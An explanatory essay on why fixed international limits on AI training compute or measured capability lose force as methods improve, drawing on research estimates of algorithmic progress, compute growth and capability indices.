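# Setting limits on AI when the frontier moves every few months

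## What a limit on AI is, and why a fixed one goes out of date

In arms limitation, rival powers agree to hold some of their weapons below a stated level. Unlike disarmament, in which the parties give a weapon up altogether, it lets each side keep its forces. Each accepts a cap because it expects the others to accept one too. Governments have limited warships and nuclear missiles this way, and some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now want something like it for their own field. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) describes one such proposal, from Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the American company OpenAI. He proposed that developers agree on common limits to what their systems can do, and stay under them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring how the systems behave.

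A battleship took years to build and served for decades, so a limit in tons kept roughly the same meaning for a while. A fixed limit on AI goes out of date much sooner because the frontier moves every few months. The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, including those their developers have not released.

### The parts of a limit

An arms limitation agreement needs a yardstick (the quantity being limited), a number on that yardstick, and a way for each party to check on the others. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, used deployed strategic warheads as its yardstick. It limited each side to 1,550 and allowed each up to eighteen on-site inspections a year.

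A numerical limit on AI can be a ceiling, which forbids whatever lies above it, or a trigger, above which duties such as reporting or testing begin. The European Union's AI Act contains a trigger of 10^25 units of training computation. A developer whose model passes it must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, but may still build and sell the model. People often confuse ceilings with triggers when they talk about "thresholds" for AI. The difference matters once a number is out of date, because an outdated trigger mostly creates needless paperwork, while an outdated ceiling bans things that nobody has reason to ban any longer.

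Limits also differ in what they restrict. A quantitative limit restricts how many weapons or how much of a resource a party may have, and a qualitative limit restricts how good a weapon or system may be. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did both, capping the total tonnage of battleships in each navy and limiting any single battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. A quantitative limit is awkward for AI because anyone who holds a model's files can easily copy them, so a count of models means little. A party could instead accept a cap on its specialised chips, which determine how many copies it can run at once. Most proposals for AI are qualitative and would limit how capable any one model may become.

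Finally, a limit is binding if it stops someone from doing what they would otherwise do. If a treaty allows each side 100 submarines and neither plans more than 60, the limit has slack, and it changes nobody's behaviour until one side wants more than 100. (Lawyers use "binding" for an obligation that a party must legally honour, so a treaty can be legally binding and still have slack in every clause.) Slack makes a limit easy to sign. It can also be deliberate, since a limit that constrains nobody today may constrain someone in five years.

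### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers and a recipe of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run enormous quantities of text through the network and it repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word. A program measures the error in each prediction and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of predictions, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, since all of these help it predict what comes next.

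A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish a long task. Developers build those skills in post-training, which today consists largely of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader scores the attempt. Training then makes the higher-scoring approaches more likely.

After training, a model can often give a better answer by using more computation, either to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning or to work alongside many copies of itself. Extra computation can therefore take the same model from mediocre to highly capable.

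A model's training compute, the total amount of computation used to train it, is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A leading AI chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them running at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips rarely run near full speed, and at a third of it the training run would use roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

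Training compute appeals to treaty drafters because it requires chips, buildings, electricity and money, which an inspector could in principle use to estimate it before the model is finished. Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring what people fear, but they can't be run until the model is built. Drafters also have to specify which stages a limit covers. A ceiling on pretraining alone lets a developer use more compute for reinforcement learning, and a ceiling on all training leaves out the compute used to answer users.

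### The argument against a fixed limit

The case against writing one number into an AI treaty runs as follows.

1. A limit has to use something that the parties can measure and check.
2. The link between that measure and the danger the parties fear shifts as the technology improves.
3. It shifts faster than the parties can renegotiate the limit.
4. So a fixed limit, one whose number stays the same until the parties renegotiate it, soon fails.

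Much of the public discussion is still about whether limits on AI can be measured. Fauchet asks what exactly the limits would be, how anyone would measure and enforce them, and whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue fairly confidently that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But an auditor of the process can check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run even if nobody has agreed how capable a model may be. To enforce a ceiling on capability, two teams of inspectors, each with only the access that a rival state would grant, would have to arrive at about the same figure for the same model, and they would have to catch a developer who was trying to fool them. A trial under those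 conditions would test whether a given measure is good enough for a treaty.

Negotiators can agree on a rule of conduct instead of a number, so that there is no figure to go out of date. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Such a rule is very hard to check, though, and neither side has explained how this one will work.

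The claim that the link shifts is easier to test, at least for training compute. Researchers could choose a fixed test of some feared skill, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help, and record each year the least compute anyone has used to train a model that passes. If that figure stays flat, the claim is false for compute. If it falls, the cause is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute, and the rate of the fall shows how quickly a compute ceiling goes out of date.

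The danger at a given test score can also change. A model that finds software flaws does the most harm while those flaws are open. Once defenders have used a similar model to find and repair them, the same score on the same test indicates less danger. So a limit can become too strict as well as too lax, and a record of test scores alone would miss this change in danger.

Whether the link shifts too fast for diplomacy depends on how long a limit keeps most of its meaning compared with how long the parties take to change it. Fauchet estimates that any standard agreed today will need revisiting within a year or two, which is a reasonable judgement, though not a measurement. American and Soviet negotiators took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to conclude their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles. If both figures are about right for AI, the parties would still be discussing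 the second version of a limit after the first had lost most of its meaning. But the answer depends on procedure as much as technology, because parties who had given some body the power to change the number in a month could tolerate a lot of drift.

The conclusion also depends on what "soon" means. The parties might think a fixed ceiling that works for three years is worth having. By this argument, such a ceiling will eventually go out of date, and when they sign, the parties may not know how long it will last.

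### Two ways for a line to fail

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will allow a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Their scientists believe that a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen would take 4 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of the day, so the limit is a quarter of the dangerous level. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for any given skill to a third each year. The real rate is uncertain, but the order of magnitude is realistic.

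After one year, training the dangerous model takes about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still over the ceiling. After two years it takes about 4.4 × 10^26, less than half of what the treaty permits. The requirement drops below the ceiling at roughly fifteen months, and from then on either side can build the model the treaty was meant to prevent without cheating. Inspectors find every developer under the ceiling and report full compliance. The ceiling may even be binding throughout, in that developers would like to train something ten times larger and cannot, but it no longer prevents the dangerous model.

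The arithmetic generalises. If D is the compute that the dangerous skill requires at signing, C is the ceiling and g is the factor by which methods improve each year, then the ceiling keeps the skill out of reach for

t = log(D / C) / log(g)

years. With D/C equal to 4 and g equal to 3, t is about 1.26. The logarithm is bad news for the drafters. Cutting the ceiling to a tenth does not make it last ten times as long; it adds a constant, about 2.1 years when g is 3 and exactly one year when g is 10.

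Cautious negotiators might take those extra two years and set the limit at 10^26 FLOP, which on these figures holds for about forty months. The limit then fails in the opposite way, by blocking harmless products. At signing, three companies in the two countries want to train anything larger, and governments can monitor three companies. But chips get cheaper and budgets grow, and two years later sixty companies want to, most of them to improve translation software or read X-rays. The limit still prevents anyone from training the dangerous model, but it also stops most of these companies from doing harmless work, and each government hears complaints from its own industry every week.

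Once a fixed limit is out of date, enforcement tends to slip. Officials may stop looking. Companies may split one training run in two and call the second a new model, move the work to a country outside the treaty, or shift it to a stage of development that the limit doesn't count. The problem is milder if the limit is a trigger for safety reports rather than a ceiling, but a regulator who used to read three reports closely may now receive sixty and miss the one that matters.

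The same limit can fail in both ways. By the fourth year of the example, the dangerous model takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lower ceiling forbids the X-ray reader and permits the pathogen guide. The example also makes the treaty look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that models become dangerous at a clear threshold and that scientists know where it is. Real negotiators would have to guess D, and at this rate they would lose a year of protection if their guess were three times too high.

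### Agreements in place in December 2026

No treaty caps the development of AI. According to government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due in November. The agreement sets no limit on either country's AI development.

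In the United States, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with President Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor should assess them too. Fourth, an independent committee of each company's board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

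So the accord has a means of checking but no yardstick and no number. A company could train a model of any capability and still comply, provided its controls worked. The accord therefore doesn't go out of date in the way described above, because a more capable model needs stronger controls to meet the same requirement. Its weakness is that the companies themselves decide what counts as working.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before, so much of it may not bind in the sense used here. The text leaves room for Congress to act later, saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Basu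 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the document deliberately light-touch and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, described it as only "a start".

It also had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first compliance review by its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

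## Limits on training compute and how fast they lose force

In the pathogen example, better methods cut the compute needed for any given skill to a third each year. Researchers' central estimates of the real rate range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The rate matters to treaty drafters because governments already write their AI thresholds in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to the compute a developer later uses to run the model.

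### Why governments chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the case for compute thresholds when the first of these rules were new. A developer can calculate a model's total training compute from its design and the amount of training data, and has good reason to do so in advance, because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. One Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 25,000 of them nearly five months. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without learning how the model works, which would help two rival states that don't want to show each other their designs. A high threshold exempts small firms and universities, since Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million.

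More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is therefore a very crude proxy for risk. They recommended using it as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, and thought that tests of the model itself should generally decide what the developer then has to do. Their argument supports using a compute threshold to trigger scrutiny, but a treaty that banned all training runs above 10^27 FLOP would rest on the crude proxy alone.

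Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds would probably fail even as triggers for further scrutiny. Small models were overtaking much larger ones, as when Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM with under 5% as many parameters. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker wanted a threshold that adjusts automatically to each year's models and draws on several measures of performance. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of thresholds, which can be crude because they are only a first filter.

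Both sides expected a fixed threshold to need revision, though Heim and Koessler could not say in which direction. Better methods are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering models of the same capability. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because otherwise it covers more and more small developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that compute gives governments a better means of control than the other inputs to AI, but also expected progress in hardware and software to reduce that advantage.

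Heim and Koessler counted it in compute's favour that an outsider could know a training run's total early, but this advantage has since lost some of its value. In 2024 a run at the frontier lasted months. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip ran at a third of its full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the data centre would pass the European Union's trigger of 10^25 FLOP in under six hours and 10^26 in a little over two days, so an inspector would have to know about such a run before it began.

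### From a safety margin to an expiry date

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the factor by which training methods have improved since a chosen date, so it keeps growing as methods improve, even under a fixed ceiling on physical compute. A skill that needed D FLOP at signing stays out of reach under a ceiling of C FLOP for ln(D / C) / ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which methods improve each year. If D is ten times C, that is about 2.1 years when g is 3 and one year when g is 10.

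A trigger also goes out of date because compute budgets grow. Suppose regulators set it at T, above the largest run to date, F, so that it catches only the next generation of models. If the largest run grows by a factor of r each year, it reaches the trigger after ln(T / F) / ln(r) years. Epoch AI estimates that r has been about 5 since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, the largest run would reach a trigger set ten times higher in about 17 months, or in 15 to 20 months across the interval.

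Training runs so far have fit that rate, though they grow in jumps. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so growth of 5× a year would have carried the frontier past 10^26 in about March 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. Grok-3 came eleven months after the trend would have crossed that threshold, but its estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP almost exactly matches the trend for its release date. The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting trigger at 10^26, which by Epoch's count no model had then exceeded. Sixteen months later, the largest run was more than four times that size.

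Growth in training compute may slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising by 2.5× a year. The leading companies have outpaced that partly by taking a larger share of the total, which Epoch AI expects to get harder within a few years. They have also trained for longer, and Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year and will reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, in about 2027. If r, the yearly growth factor, fell to 2.5, a tenfold gap would last two and a half years.

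### What researchers have measured

To estimate g, researchers need to know how capable each model is and how much compute went into it. Most tests are too easy or too hard for all but a few years' worth of models, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one numerical scale. It then estimates how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of natural log compute. Frontier models had been improving by 0.297 points a year beyond what their compute explained. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability had been falling about sixfold each year.

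The team makes clear that this figure is uncertain. The slope of 0.168 comes from only twelve models, and the yearly factor differs across the three generations, including 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When the team looked at the models with the most efficient recipes of their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

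*The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked what companies charge for answers from openly available models, divided out the fall in hardware costs, and attributed the remaining improvement of about 3× a year to better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this figure beside an older Epoch AI estimate that training requirements halve every eight months and a 2025 guess of about 4× from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The 3× figure measures how cheap a model is to run, so it is less relevant to a ceiling on training than the other two.

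The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty with a ceiling on training compute. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then averages the slopes. Few models qualify at any one level, so the slopes are erratic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold improvement in a month is a 5^12-fold, or 240 million-fold, improvement in a year.

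Ho's own best guess, counting post-training as well as pretraining, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* (cost of running models) | 3 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) | 15 months (7 months to indefinitely) |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient recipes | 9 (3 to 40) | 13 months (7 to 25) |
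| Epoch AI, all training compute | 10 (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 | 7 months |

The rate in the last row is for catching up, which is easier than going first because the follower can study the leader's methods and sometimes train on the leader's outputs. If stronger models already exist somewhere, that rate is the right one for judging how soon a treaty's ceiling fails. If the ceiling binds everyone and nobody has built the dangerous model, there is no leader to copy, and the rate ought to be lower. A drafter could reasonably plan on a year for each factor of ten, though the true figure might be seven months or three years.

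Individual models show what the decay looks like. Epoch AI publishes a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. GPT-4 scores 126. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, barely a quarter of GPT-4's compute. Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147 and took something like 5 × 10^26, though that estimate is speculative. So a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP signed in early 2023 would have forbidden GPT-4 and permitted a model that roughly matches Grok 4 on about an eightieth of the compute. (Whether Moonshot could have built Kimi K2.5 in a world without the larger models is another matter.)

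### Capability that the count leaves out

The formula treats the decay as smooth, but some techniques shrink the margin sharply all at once. *Beyond Training* reports four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more compute than usual when the model answers. If a technique that nobody knew at signing makes a model as good as one trained on b times the compute, the margin falls from D/C to D/(C × b) as soon as someone discovers it, so a technique with b = 10 would reduce a tenfold margin to 1.

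Post-training was the first surprise. In May 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, many different companies fine-tuned the same model, and measuring the compute again each time would have been impractical. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would, but they expected further gains to be incremental and thought post-training was unlikely to move a model ahead by several generations.

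Four months later OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that its index has since risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 for models without such training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some tests reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

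The European rule handles this better than it would have under Heim and Koessler's advice, because its preamble counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data towards the total. A treaty could do the same, but inspectors would then have to follow a model for as long as anyone was still training it. They would also be looking for small amounts of compute, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

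In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks from technology, describes another gap in these limits. If using more compute to answer makes a model more capable, someone could give a model trained below the threshold enough compute when answering to match one trained above it. Any given model eventually stops improving, and Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. But researchers can delay that point, and Ord shows a case in which performance kept improving through a 10,000-fold increase.

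Adding this compute to the threshold is hard because the total would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. Ord suggests a second, lower training threshold as one possible fix, which would help but would also cover many more models. The gap would also benefit some parties more than others. A company serving a hundred million customers can't use a thousand times the usual compute on each answer, but a military agency that wants one weapon design or one way into a network can. The means to do this are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×.

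Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could let a developer under a compute ceiling match the best available teacher model, but not go much further. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and needed 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting counts only that 3% towards the new model's total and leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. The loophole is therefore largest when strong models exist outside the agreement or predate it. Negotiators who wanted to close it would have to decide what happens to models above the ceiling that companies already have, including unreleased ones.

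### How many models, and on what machines

Over time, a fixed compute ceiling limits capability less, and a fixed compute trigger covers more models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 published models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The count is uncertain because Epoch AI infers compute from test scores when developers disclose too little. When it checked that method against models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to follow a trend, but no government would accept it as evidence that a rival had broken a treaty.

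*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that if total AI compute grows about 4.1× a year, there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). If the threshold were instead set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, a steady 14 to 16 new models would exceed it each year. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. These forecasts may prove too high, since capable models can fall back below a threshold when developers choose smaller ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

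Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast for 2027. Epoch AI's May 2026 table of models has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the largest run it lists is still Grok 4, from July 2025. Compute is easy to count with access to the data centre, which an agreement would have to provide.

Once a model exists, copies of it can spread beyond any inspector's reach. Since January 2026, the best models with published files have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. In August 2025, it found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Developers often tune small models for the tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

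This applies to running models, and training them still takes far more hardware. But it shortens the time that matters to a treaty. If the formula puts a dangerous skill within a large developer's permitted compute after fifteen months, and some developer publishes its model files, as several now do, models with that skill could run on home computers perhaps a year later.

### Whether a binding ceiling slows its own decay

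All these estimates come from years when training runs grew enormously, and a ceiling on training compute would stop that growth. If better methods depend on bigger runs, the ceiling would also slow progress on methods, and so would lose force more slowly than the estimates suggest.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier estimate that AI methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, removed the improvements of those years, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. The changes they tested together accounted for less than a 10× gain. From the literature, they estimated that the changes they could not test added less than another 10×, which leaves most of the 22,000× unexplained.

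Researchers explained much of the remaining gain in training efficiency by training models at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced after 2017, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The researchers extrapolate that the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions may have come from these two, whose benefits grew as training budgets rose.

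How long a ceiling of C FLOP remains effective depends on how much more developers can get out of the same C FLOP each year. If gains at a constant scale were less than 100× over eleven years, the yearly factor was at most about 1.5, and a tenfold margin would last at least five and a half years. A fixed ceiling could then last longer than the two and a half years that American and Soviet negotiators needed for their first agreements, and the argument against fixed limits would be much weaker for compute.

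There are good reasons not to rely on this. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. Frontier runs are now more than a thousand times larger than that. The team did not study post-training and used other people's estimates for the contribution of better data, which Ho suspects explains a large part of recent progress. Ho also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute drives nearly all improvement.

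A ceiling might still slow progress by making new methods harder to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. For the innovations that required the most compute, the amount had been doubling every year. Even so, a team limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could have developed half of the 36. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

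The two findings are compatible, because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find an improvement and the MIT team measured the scale at which improvements become useful. A researcher can discover something on eight chips that makes little difference until someone uses it in a run of 10^26 FLOP. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues found that a handful produce most of the gain, so the half that survives a strict cap could be worth much less than half the progress, or much more. A treaty ceiling would also be far looser than the caps Barnett modelled. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a laboratory could run experiments of any size up to that limit, and as many as it could afford.

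A company that is not allowed to use its chips for one enormous run would probably run more experiments than it does now. It could also use the chips to generate better data, to do reinforcement learning if the ceiling leaves that out, and to let models reason longer when they answer. AI systems are also doing more of the research. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of work rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. All of this pushes g back up, so it is safer to plan for the measured rates than to count on a slowdown.

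If a compute ceiling slows progress because the best methods need scale, it also creates an overhang, meaning unused capacity to advance that developers can release quickly once the limit ends. Developers would keep designing methods that work best in training runs larger than the ceiling allows. If the ceiling then rose tenfold, effective compute could rise by well over tenfold, because the larger runs would produce gains from those methods that did not appear in smaller ones.

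## Limits on measured capability

A ceiling on training compute limits capability less over time because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on Anthropic's disclosures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that the frontier AI laws of California and New York use 10^26 as their threshold.

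A limit on what a model can do appears to avoid this decay. In the pathogen example, the two states would agree on a test of whether a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and would forbid any model that passes. Better methods would bring developers to the forbidden level sooner, but they wouldn't change what the treaty forbids. Because the treaty would limit the dangerous capability itself, g, the factor by which methods improve each year, drops out of the calculation.

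All of this depends on a test that keeps separating weaker models from stronger ones for as long as the treaty lasts and gives two rival testers roughly the same result.

### Tests that run out

MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was the standard measure of language models for several years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, random guessing scores 25%, and GPT-3, the best model when MMLU came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the result.

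A ceiling of 60% on MMLU would still have been clear in 2025, but it would have forbidden nearly every model worth using. Parties who wanted to raise it would have had only the few points between GPT-4's score and 93% to work with, and two years of rapid progress had moved the best scores by less than four points. Drafters who expect to revise a limit therefore need a test hard enough for models nobody has built yet.

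METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures their length by how long skilled people take to do them. A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a test score, but METR can only measure it well if it has tasks about that long and people to time on them.

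Tests can't measure a model's ability precisely if their tasks are too short. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, and a new model completes 85% of them. METR's method assumes that a model's odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. If that factor is 1.65, the model would complete half of the tasks that take people about 175 hours. If it is 2.2, the estimate falls to about 75 hours. Only longer tasks could settle which estimate is right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for the last quarter of 2026, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

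A time horizon may also be a poor guide to what a model does outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from capability scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real work comes with unclear goals and missing information. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so no fixed conversion would correct for it, and a ceiling written in test hours could turn out far stricter than its drafters meant.

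### Scores that pool many tests

A capability index puts off the day when a test runs out. Epoch AI's index, the one on which GPT-4 scores 126, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each test item a difficulty b, and the chance that the model gets the item right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Statisticians fit all the abilities and difficulties together, and the models that have taken both an old test and a new one tie the two to the same scale. Testers can then drop an exam that everyone passes and add a harder one. Anthropic has built its own version from internal and external tests, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it can estimate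 a model's score from any subset of them.

Epoch AI dates the faster growth that came with reasoning models to April 2024. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* puts Epoch's frontier trend at 16.6 points a year now. Anthropic's version has been rising faster. METR drew a trend of about 29 points a year through Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph several ways and found that a single jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a moderately steeper slope, also fits quite well. More recently, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in September, and an internal model reached 186.3 in November.

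An index is precise enough to track a trend, but negotiators need to know whether a particular model is above or below a limit. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. At 16.6 points a year, that interval spans about five months of progress. Two honest inspectors could disagree by that much about a model near the limit, and the developer would side with the lower figure.

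The organization that maintains an index can also change its units. On an earlier version of its scale, for example, Epoch AI reported that the frontier was improving by about 0.6 units a year. Such changes are harmless in research, but a treaty that sets a limit of "150 points" would have to specify the version of the index and who may add tests to it.

### What the tester can bring out

A model's test score depends partly on the tester's choices, because the same model does better with more attempts, more compute per answer, better tools, or a little extra training on similar tasks. Anthropic's December figures put GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, three points behind Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in publicly available ones. That difference could account for the whole gap.

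Developers who want to sell a model have a strong reason to bring out its best performance, but a capability ceiling would give them a reason not to. An outside inspector might get only a few weeks and limited access, while users later have years and share what they learn. A model that can't do the tasks in a pathogen test when inspectors run it may be able to do them eighteen months later because someone has written better software around it, even though the model itself is unchanged. A capability ceiling, like a compute ceiling, can therefore stop limiting what models can do even while everyone complies.

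Negotiators could specify in the treaty how much effort goes into testing, for instance by fixing the compute per answer and giving inspectors the right to train the model further. That would make scores comparable between countries, but it would also tie the test to the budgets of the year the treaty was signed, while the means of getting more out of a model keep growing.

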